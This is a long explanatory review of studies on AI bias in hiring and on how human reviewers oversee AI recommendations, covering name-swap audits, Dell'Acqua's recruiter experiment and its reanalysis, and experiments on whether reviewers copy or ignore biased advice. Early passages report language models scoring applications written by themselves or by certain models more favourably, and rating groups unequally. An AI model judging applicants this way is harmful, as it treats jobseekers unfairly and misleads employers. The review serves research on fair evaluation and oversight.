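Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the large one reduced the bias of all three large models to between 23% and 30%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because two voters who chose at random would halve the bias of any third voter and make the panel worse at spotting the better summary.

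A newer test suggests that the problem shrinks when the scoring model has more information about the applicant. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a real CV with a job. Nine of the models then scored the applications out of 10. When they were given only the letter, the most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above the average. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Self-preference remained, reaching 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

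In the worst case, the strong candidates all used a small free model and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates lost their place because of this mismatch, in addition to roughly two who would have lost it even if everyone had used the same model. Every letter was written by AI, so the result doesn't measure the gap between AI and human writing, which Pagan and colleagues expect to be larger. They also note that an employer can't see which tool an applicant used, so it could never find the pattern in its hiring records.

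### Interview answers from Britain and India

Language models can rate groups of applicants differently even after names are removed. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 jobseekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland answering interview questions on video. They removed names, cities and employers from the transcripts and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate them from 1 to 5. Both models rated the Indian transcripts clearly lower on whether a recruiter should hire the person, the impression they made and how well they told a story. Median ratings ran from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK and Ireland group. After Rao and colleagues accounted for sentence length, vocabulary and similar features, a gap of 0.44 points remained in the hiring ratings.

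The researchers then put names back into 50 Indian transcripts, varying gender, caste and region, and found no reliable effect. A name-swap audit would therefore have missed that the models rated one group well below the other.

It is unclear whether the gap is bias, because the two groups differed in other ways and no human interviewers rated the same answers. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and probably had more experience to talk about. The British group also spoke English as their first language, and the software that transcribed the videos makes more mistakes with non-Western accents. The study shows how much a name swap can miss, but it does not show that the Indian candidates deserved higher marks.

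Removing names from résumés has a similar weakness. Wilson and Caliskan note that places, colleges and choice of words also hint at who someone is, and that some of these hints cannot be separated from the achievements an employer wants to know about.

### What one search or one summary can't reveal

A reviewer who examines the results of a whole search, rather than single files, still sees very little. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 data to calculate the impact ratio separately for each simulated search. For one model's ranking of White and Black men, the ratio averaged 0.763, ranged from 0.042 to 1, and fell below 0.8 in 55% of searches.

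Chance alone often produces low ratios, even with 50 places to fill. If a coin toss decided which of two equally large groups got each place, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The sign of bias in the 2024 audit was that Black men came out behind in all 27 tests.

Bias can also reach a reviewer through a summary without a score. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million AI-written summaries of résumés, varying only the names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise varied slightly with the name, mostly in a few extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the errors went in both directions, so an audit that compares group averages might miss them. Researchers have tested whether people correct biased recommendations, but a recruiter who reads one lukewarm summary has no second version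 to compare it with.

### What the audits leave out

Most of these applications were artificial. An and colleagues used standardised résumés for entry-level jobs, which are simpler than real ones, and none of the people whose CVs Pagan and colleagues used had applied for the job in question. Researchers also tend to test the underlying models rather than the hiring products, because vendors rarely give outsiders access, though New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

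Swapping the names on applications can expose unfair treatment even when nobody knows who would do the job best, because two otherwise identical applications should get the same result, but it can't show whether that result was right. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of eight AI platforms, found that some that appeared unbiased were only matching keywords and could not evaluate candidates. None of these audits measures validity, because none of the applicants in them started the job.

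## Why reviewers stop checking: a model and its test on 181 recruiters

Audits test an AI tool alone, but most employers count on a recruiter to catch its mistakes. Checking every file takes effort, and when the tool is nearly always right, most of that effort changes nothing. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, argues that a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions because the person supervising it stops checking. Dell'Acqua modelled this formally and tested the model on 181 professional recruiters.

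### When a check is worth the effort

In the model, an applicant is either good (q = 1) or bad (q = 0). Before anyone looks at the file, the probability that the applicant is good is p. The tool gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and good applicants tend to score higher. How much higher depends on the tool's precision, a. Two formulas describe how common each score is:

Good applicants: a × s^(a−1)

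Bad applicants: a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

When a = 1, both formulas equal 1 for every score, so good and bad applicants score alike and the tool is useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and bad applicants' scores near 0.

The reviewer sees the score and works out how likely the applicant is to be good. Bayes' rule gives this probability, known as the posterior:

P(good | s) = p × s^(a−1) ÷ [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

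The reviewer can now follow the tool or check the file. Checking always reveals the truth but reduces the reviewer's payoff by C. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking yields 1 − C. Following the tool yields the posterior for a hire, or 1 minus the posterior for a rejection. Checking is worthwhile only when the tool leaves enough doubt, with a posterior between C and 1 − C.

Suppose half the applicants are good (p = 0.5) and C = 0.2, so the reviewer checks whenever the posterior probability that an applicant is good is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a weak tool (a = 1.5) gives an applicant a score of 0.8, the posterior is 0.67 and the reviewer opens the file. If a better tool (a = 2.5) gives the same score, the posterior is 0.89 and the reviewer hires the applicant without opening it.

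### How a better tool can produce more mistakes

The table applies these values of p and C to three tools. The numbers are an illustration calculated from the formulas and do not appear in Dell'Acqua's paper.

| Precision a | Tool alone is right | Reviewer checks | Unchecked files per 1,000 | Mistakes per 1,000 | Reviewer and tool together are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 101 | 14 | 98.6% |
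| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 609 | 43 | 95.7% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 881 | 22 | 97.8% |

Every mistake comes from an unchecked file. When the employer replaces the 65% tool with the 82% one, the error rate among unchecked files halves, from 14% to 7%. But the reviewer now leaves six times as many files unchecked, so the number of mistakes triples. With the 94% tool, the error rate drops to 2.5% and the number of unchecked files grows by less than half, so the number of mistakes falls.

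Dell'Acqua proves that this dip is a general feature of the model. The reviewer must check everything when the tool is useless and nothing when it is perfect, so decisions are flawless at both extremes and worse in between. With the numbers above, decisions are worst when the tool is right about 80% of the time. To match the results with the 65% tool, a better tool would have to be right about 96% of the time.

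The reviewer in this model is acting rationally by checking less. The average value of a decision, after subtracting 0.2 for each check, rises from 0.81 to 0.88 to 0.95 as the tool improves. Accuracy falls because the effort saved by skipping checks outweighs the extra mistakes. The result is worse only for an employer that cares about mistakes but not about the reviewer's time.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who can spend the time they save on further projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises their total output. Output can fall only if they overrate the AI and reduce their effort too much. For a recruiter with 350 applications, it matters whether they use the time saved on easy files to read the difficult ones or to finish early.

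Dell'Acqua's model also implies that algorithm aversion improves decisions. If the tool has a precision of 2.5 but the reviewer believes it is 1.5, the reviewer checks 86% of files instead of 39%, and 99.9% of decisions are right instead of 95.7%. This result depends entirely on the assumption that checking always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes that assumption for simplicity and expects the dip to remain without it. The benefit of aversion may not, because a fallible reviewer who distrusts a good tool will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

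### The experiment

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform and paid each for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged about $40. All had at least a year's experience in HR. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview. Dell'Acqua told them to consider only mathematical ability and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

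Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills in 24 countries, so each "applicant" was a real person with a known maths score. A decision was right if the recruiter invited someone above the threshold or rejected someone below it.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of four conditions: no AI, a tool that was correct about 75% of the time, one that was correct about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" tool that reported the answer. The two imperfect tools came from an earlier study in which some 400 software engineers had written programs to predict the maths scores. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters in the instructions how accurate their tool was.

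Everyone judged the first four applications unaided. In the next eight, those with a tool practised using it, and all recruiters learned after each of these 12 decisions whether they had been right. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. That leaves 5,184 decisions. The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one:

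| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They were also much less likely to follow their tool's advice. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by counting clicks to open sections of the application, but these did not differ reliably between the groups.

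"Falling asleep" is a slightly misleading name, because recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each file as recruiters with no tool, and opened as many sections. The recruiters with the weaker tool were the unusual group, taking about 50% longer. Nobody was short of time either, since an hour for 44 applications allows more than a minute for each.

### How strong is the accuracy result?

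The paper's main claim is that recruiters with the weaker tool made better decisions. In yes/no decisions, they outperformed recruiters with the 85% tool by one percentage point (p ≈ 0.5). If the two tools had the same effect, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

The case for the claim therefore rests on the 10-point scale, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. A right decision scores 10 if the recruiter was extremely confident and 6 if not confident at all, while a wrong one scores between 5 and 1. The lead on this scale was 0.21 points, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after Dell'Acqua also allowed for recruiters' experience and initial accuracy. Confidence doesn't affect whether an applicant is invited, but a group can raise its score by being surer of its right decisions or less sure of its wrong ones, without making more right decisions.

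Accounts of the study tend to overstate its findings. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though that difference too could be chance. But Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Recruiters with the weaker tool led those without AI by 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, although Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that they learned to work with the tool and improved.

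### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker tool's benefit to experienced recruiters. About 72% of the recruiters agreed that they had considerable HR experience. Splitting the sample gives these shares of right decisions:

| HR experience | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |

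Experienced recruiters gained three points from the weaker tool, while the others gained almost nothing, probably because people with some skill of their own have more to add to a poor tool. With the perfect tool the order reversed, because experienced recruiters overruled it more often and were wrong every time they did. But only about a dozen of the less experienced recruiters worked in each condition, so the differences between the two groups may be due to chance.

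Previous experience of AI advice in recruiting did not make people more complacent. Recruiters who had it spent 16 seconds longer on each application with the weaker tool than with no tool, while those without it spent seven seconds longer.

### The tool would have done better alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a comparison that Dell'Acqua's paper doesn't dwell on. Recruiters were right about 72% of the time alone, 75% with the weaker tool and 74% with the better one, but the better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters did not improve on the weaker tool's accuracy, and they lowered the better tool's by about 11 percentage points. Collins, who writes about behavioural science, concludes that they should have relied on the AI more, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

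This result also contradicts the model. The model assumes that every check finds the truth, so the reviewer and the tool together can never do worse than the tool alone. In the experiment, checks relied on the judgement of recruiters, who were right 72% of the time without help.

The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of what the overrides did. Out of 100 recommendations from the 85% tool, recruiters rejected about 26. For 74.4 decisions to end up right, about 18.4 of those overrides must have hit correct recommendations and about 7.8 must have fixed mistakes:

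85 − 18.4 + 7.8 = 74.4

On this estimate, the recruiters caught half of the 85% tool's 15 mistakes but introduced more than two new mistakes for each one they caught. By the same calculation, recruiters using the 75% tool would have caught nearly 24 of its 25 mistakes while overruling 23 correct recommendations, which is hard to believe given how they performed without help. The published rates of following the tool may not be simple counts of agreement, so the estimate for the 85% tool is also only approximate.

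No such estimate is needed for the perfect tool, because every override of it was a mistake. Recruiters were told in the instructions that its recommendations had been right in more than 99% of cases, but they still rejected about 15% of them. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, although the experiment is famous for showing the opposite.

Similar results are common outside hiring. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists showed no measurable improvement when they had a highly capable tool. They responded to its predictions but gave too much weight to their own judgement.

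### Very good, or merely good

Collins also doubts that the tools' accuracy caused the differences in behaviour. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the 75% tool as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". They also said the developers were "very pleased" with the candidates the better tool had selected, but only "pleased" with those selected by the weaker one. Any of these phrases, or the percentages, could have made recruiters more or less careful. Collins suspects it was the wording, because people seldom react differently to figures as close as 75% and 85%.

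The practice round does little to settle this. Over eight applications, the better tool would make about one mistake on average and the weaker tool two, so recruiters could hardly tell from practice which one they had. If the wording did matter, an employer could use the better tool and still get more careful reviewing by describing the tool modestly. An experiment that varied the wording and the numbers separately would show whether that works.

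Collins expects that the accuracy result would not replicate, because the difference between the treatments was small and the p-value only just reached the usual threshold. The effect on time and effort seems more likely to hold up because the difference in time is large, although the click data do not support it. There seems to be no direct replication with recruiters and no journal version. In 2026 the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the study as a 2022 working paper. It concluded from the study that employers should design for how people react to a tool, and cautioned against reading it as advice to deploy worse models.

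### A larger test with fact-checkers

The closest later experiment supports part of the model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024, and they could look things up. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when this probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

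People do put in less effort when a tool leaves little doubt, but the effect was too weak for more precise AI information to do harm, so the dip in Dell'Acqua's model did not appear. Again, the bigger problem was that participants overruled the AI too often. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI.

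People were useful where the AI was unsure. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. The best arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide the clear cases and give people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that this would be 75.1% accurate, compared with 73.5% when people decided everything with the AI's help and 73.3% when the AI decided everything. The results of a second experiment were within 1.6 points of all their predictions.

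These margins are small, and they shrink as models improve. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of labour would be negligibly better than leaving everything to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), splitting cases by confidence gave 90.3% accuracy, better than either the human raters or the AI alone. But as the raters became more skilled, showing them the AI's judgements and confidence began to make them less accurate, which is another reason to keep testing such arrangements.

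Reviewers can also err by overruling the AI too little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had got right and by five points, which may be chance, on those it had got wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more often than not.

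### Paying people to stay alert

If reviewers stop checking because it isn't worth the effort, an employer could try to make it worthwhile. Interviews with AI users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that circumstances affect how much people check. Participants checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. One began checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

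Bonuses for accuracy have to grow as the tool improves, though, because a reviewer's effort changes the result only when the tool is wrong. If the tool errs on 15 files in 100, a careful reviewer has 15 chances to earn a bonus that a careless one would miss. If it errs on 1.5 files in 100, each bonus has to be ten times as large to justify the same care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if payment depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking grows without limit as the tool's error rate approaches zero. It suggests planting known errors among the files so that reviewers can still earn bonuses by checking.

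Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises related work by Bastani and Cachon, who reach a conclusion similar to Dell'Acqua's by looking at wages. An employer that needs vigilant reviewers may rationally prefer a less reliable tool, because it can then pay them less to stay vigilant. Motivating reviewers also costs less when the tool's weaknesses are predictable, because they know which cases to check.

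### Which hiring tasks resemble this one

Dell'Acqua wants reviewers to stay alert, and Collins wants to remove them. Which advice is better depends on what the reviewer can add. The recruiters who spent an extra ten seconds on each file were still no more accurate than the 75% tool alone. The extra attention helped little because they were guessing a maths score from the same kind of information as the tool, and the tool had learned from data on how such guesses turn out.

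Collins is right about that kind of task, which needs a narrow target, a measurable answer, and a file with no information that the tool lacks. One example is predicting from application forms which applicants will pass a training course, if the employer has records of everyone who took it. The employer can test the tool and its recruiters on the same past cases. If the tool is clearly more accurate, requiring a recruiter's yes or no on each new case will probably make the results worse. An employer that wants to know about applicants' mathematical ability could more simply give them a maths test.

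The experiment is a poor guide to late-stage decisions, and its 85% figure is no reason to hand them over to AI. A manager choosing between two finalists has met them both, and one appraising an employee may know that sales fell because a major client went bankrupt. Dell'Acqua expects attention to matter most where workers have such information of their own. A survey score also can't establish whether the manager chose well, because that depends on what the job requires and how much each requirement matters.

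Most résumé screening lies somewhere in between. As in the experiment, a recruiter spends 20 or 30 seconds on a file that the software has already scored. But the employer doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a tool trained to copy past decisions may be predicting whom recruiters liked. Dell'Acqua could tell each recruiter that the tool was right in 75% or 85% of cases, but few employers could honestly give such a figure.

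## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased recommendations

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study lost much of a good tool's accuracy by overruling it in the wrong cases. Reviewers of a biased tool also need to choose the right cases to overrule, rejecting its advice where it favours a group and accepting the rest.

In two large experiments on whether reviewers can correct biased recommendations, neither group of participants did so. Members of an American online panel mostly copied the biased advice, while European professionals mostly ignored whatever advice they got.

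### Five résumés and four minutes

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 528 supplied usable data. In each trial, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Eight of the 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, paid more than $110,000 a year, and the other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid less than $35,000.

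Four of the five candidates were qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could choose four of similar quality for each job. Names and club memberships signalled race. For example, Jamal Washington might be treasurer of the Black Student Union, and Todd Miller treasurer of the Student Union. The fifth candidate's work history was for a different occupation, so anyone who picked that candidate was probably not paying attention.

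In each trial, the participant had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, so the picks were always either two White candidates and one non-White candidate or the reverse.

Everyone did the first trial without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated tool that was neutral, moderately biased or strongly biased, in random order. The neutral tool recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The strongly biased tool recommended both members of one group and neither member of the other. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on the rate at which three real language models had preferred White candidates, and also tested the same bias in reverse. In the 2024 audit, these models' preference for White names reversed when the names were equally common, so the "moderate" bias may be stronger than the racial bias of a typical tool.

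The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the tool had recommended each group, which left 1,526. The table shows how often the tool's advice favoured White candidates and how often participants gave them most of the places:

| Tool's advice | High-paid jobs: tool | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: tool | Low-paid jobs: participants |
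|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Strongly for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Strongly for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral advice, participants showed no reliable preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they chose each group at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. When the tool's bias was strong, their rate differed from the tool's reliably but only slightly.

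The result is easier to compare with other studies as an impact ratio. In 100 trials with a 90% majority for White candidates, participants would pick 190 of the 200 White candidates and 110 of the 200 others:

55% ÷ 95% = 0.58

The ratio is about 1 without AI and 0.71 with AI that is moderately biased towards White candidates. In this design it cannot fall below 0.5, even if reviewers always follow the tool, because they pick three of four candidates and so must include at least one from the group the tool rejects.

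### What the 90% figure means

Two press descriptions of the study are misleading: Norton's (2026) headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, and HR Dive's statement that participants with severely biased tools followed the suggestions about 90% of the time.

The university's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), describes the participants as 528 people who worked with simulated models. They were not recruiters. Asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing staff, 39% said "a small amount", the most common answer. They each earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, regardless of whom they picked, and nobody got or lost a job as a result.

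The 90% also applies only to strong bias in high-paid jobs, and it isn't a rate of following advice. It is the probability that the favoured group got two of the three places, which would have happened about half the time without any advice. Suppose participants obeyed the tool in some trials and chose as they would have without AI in the rest. To produce the 90%, they would have to obey in about 81% of trials:

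0.81 × 100% + 0.19 × 49% = 90%

The same calculation gives 67% to 74% for low-paid jobs. These rates are still high, but they leave more room for independent judgement than the headline figure does.

Most importantly, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't lower the quality of the candidates chosen. Even a participant who had read all four résumés needed some way to drop one, and using the tool's advice was a sensible way to save effort. The experiment can't show whether the same people would have passed over a clearly better candidate on a tool's advice.

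That limits the finding, but the bias can still do harm. If a tool breaks every tie in favour of one group, the employer discriminates, even though each choice looks reasonable. Ties and near-ties are also common in screening, where a recruiter may have 40 acceptable applicants for ten interviews. Each participant also saw the strongly biased tool only once, so there was no pattern to notice, and two White candidates recommended for one job may simply be the best two.

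### People who thought the advice was poor

Training people to be sceptical of AI may not be enough to stop biased recommendations from influencing them. At the end of their study, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good the recommendations were. About half called them good, but those who called them poor were also influenced. When the tool strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-paid jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than without AI.

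Among participants who said the advice had not been important, strong bias in line with American stereotypes (White candidates for high-paid jobs, others for low-paid ones) changed choices by only 4% on average, while strong bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias when it is obvious, and that bias matching familiar stereotypes is more obvious.

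This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups. People rated the advice after making their choices, so some may have called it unimportant because they had rejected it. The finding still gives employers reason to doubt reviewers who say they don't rely on a tool, since many people who said this had made very different choices when they saw the advice.

The study also tested a remedy that many employers already use, the implicit association test. People press keys to sort words and pictures quickly, and faster responses to some pairings are taken as a sign of unconscious associations. Here the test paired race with social status. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and the rest afterwards. Among those who took it first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-paid jobs was about 13% higher. For Asian candidates, the change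 came in low-paid jobs instead, where preference for them fell by about as much.

The statistical support for this is weak. Taking the test first changed how participants treated high-paid and low-paid jobs overall (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant, including those behind the 13%. Because the overall effect combines trials with and without AI, it suggests that people relied less on stereotypes after the test, but it is little evidence that they were better at resisting a biased tool. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. Taking a test about race may also have revealed the purpose of the study, which the researchers had concealed by telling participants that it was about efficiency and whether AI and people agree.

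### An experiment with professionals and real results

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in which some candidates really were better than others. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring half, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and they managed 61 on average. For the lending half, each applicant decided how much of a loan to repay.

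The researchers then trained two tools for each task to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" tool used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from five questions about motivation and confidence rather than an actual interview. The "generic" tool used the same information plus gender and nationality. Both generic tools strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

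In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in the two countries, half in human resources and half in banking, chose between these applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues randomly assigned each person to use no AI, the fair tool or the generic tool. Participants first stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred, and then saw their answers in a table. Next, they chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those with a tool saw a grade for each characteristic, from double plus to double minus, and an overall grade.

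HR staff were paid according to the applicants they chose. They received four points for every sum a chosen applicant had got right, minus a wage of 100 points for that applicant. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, so a typical applicant with 61 correct sums earned them 144 points, or about €6.20.

The researchers also told professionals with the generic tool that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair tool that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.

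### Advice that few people took

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would have reached about the same rate by following the tool in one case in ten and choosing at random in the other nine. They followed the fair tool no more often than the generic one.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab summed this up in a 2025 article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, saying that overseers are "just as likely" to follow advice whether or not the AI is programmed for fairness. This is correct, but overseers largely ignored both tools, and a reader could easily think they followed the advice of both.

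The professionals paid for this. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the tool recommended. The last column converts the difference into money:

| Group | Result without AI | Result with the tool | If they had followed the tool | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR, generic tool | 59.1 sums | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums | €0.84 |
| HR, fair tool | 59.1 sums | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums | €0.22 |
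| Banking, generic tool | 109.1 points repaid | 109.8 points | 119.8 points | €0.43 |
| Banking, fair tool | 109.1 points repaid | 107.2 points | 114.9 points | €0.33 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance, and having a tool did not help them. In a conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues note that most participants would have done best by always following either tool. They conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

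The tools' advantage may be overstated because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants who later appeared as candidates, with no separate test group. The gap between 59.9 and 61.2 sums could easily disappear with new applicants.

"Aversion" is a better word for rejecting the fair tool's advice than the generic tool's, because someone might reject the generic tool's advice in order to treat women fairly. That is a good reason to give up 84 cents, and an employer should want reviewers like that. However, the professionals did not trust the fair tool more, which they would have done if fairness had been their motive. They did not even rate it as fairer, although the instructions had just told them what it did.

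Inattention may also explain some of the low adherence. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, a lenient cutoff for a survey with instructions, comprehension questions, 12 choices and a long questionnaire. But the choices were not random, because the professionals more often chose applicants with more education and better interview scores. They seem to have had firm but mistaken ideas about who would be good at addition.

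### How the generic tool changed the outcome

The AI's bias affected decisions even though adherence to its recommendations was low. Without AI, the HR staff favoured women, although 51% of all the professionals had said they preferred male applicants. This advantage disappeared with the fair tool and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic tool.

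The full report is more cautious. It finds that both tools reduced discrimination against men overall, and that the reversal occurred among male professionals, with a weaker effect among women. The generic tool's grades for gender only marginally influenced choices. Since even the strongest advice moved choices by about five points, the reversal was probably small. The study is good evidence that biased advice can push a group of reviewers in the wrong direction, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

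The result for nationality is clearer. The generic tool made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they chose alone, and it happened even though they had read that the tool took nationality into account. The fair tool did not change the German professionals' preference for Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether an accurate and unbiased tool might help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man 6, and a manager hires the man unless the woman seems at least two points better. A perfect tool reports 7 and 6, so the man gets the job. Without a tool, the manager has to guess, and might hire the woman after overestimating the gap between them, for example by putting her at 8 and the man at 5.

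In the experiment, people who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, although having a tool did not consistently strengthen or weaken this link. The conference paper's conclusion was that people overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences, but they appear to have acted on those preferences about as much as they would have without it.

### What the professionals said afterwards

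The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, nine Italians and four Germans, for an hour each. Most liked using AI to process data, were less keen on using it to guide decisions and trusted it least to judge people's softer qualities. They believed they were better than software at assessing an individual case. Several said they considered how facts about a person fit together, whereas the tool just added up separate points.

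The reviewers may have been wrong about both the tool and themselves. The model could take combinations of facts into account, but the display showed a separate plus or minus for each fact, which made the model look cruder than it was. Gaudeul and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people themselves tend to add up facts one by one. The explanation was meant to help reviewers understand the tool, but it may have given them a poor reason to dismiss it.

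In the interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests and instructions before their own view of what was fair. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another would accept or reject a criterion depending on company policy. Such a reviewer has no reason to object to a tool's bias if it matches what managers seem to want.

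Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well. Some wanted information that the experiment had not supplied, such as a résumé. These requests are reasonable, since human reviewers need this information. But 13 volunteers can't explain why 1,411 people behaved as they did, and people's own accounts were a poor guide in the main experiment, where those who said they had relied on the tool were no more likely than other participants to have followed it.

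### Why one group copied and the other did not

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 528 members of an online panel, US | 1,411 HR and banking staff, Italy and Germany |
| Task | Pick three of five résumés | Pick one of two short profiles, 12 times |
| Candidates | Four about equally good | Unequal, with a known result |
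| Warning about bias | None | The researchers explained what the tool did |
| Pay | The same whatever they chose | A bonus that depended on the choice |
| Response to the strongest advice | Favoured group got most places 85% to 91% of the time | Followed about 55% of the time |

The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the candidates were equally qualified. The Americans were choosing between equal candidates and had almost nothing else to go on, so the tool's recommendation decided their choice. The Europeans could see that one applicant had a degree or a better interview score, and had just written down how much such things mattered to them. Surati and colleagues recommend that recruiters state their own reasoning before they see AI output. The European professionals did something close to that, and then largely stuck to their own criteria. This may have protected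 their independence, but it did not improve their choices.

Money can't explain the result by itself. A bonus for good choices should have made the European participants follow the tools more, because the tools chose better than they did. However, the participants got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn that the tools were better, and the sums were small. A bonus may have encouraged them to try harder with their own judgement.

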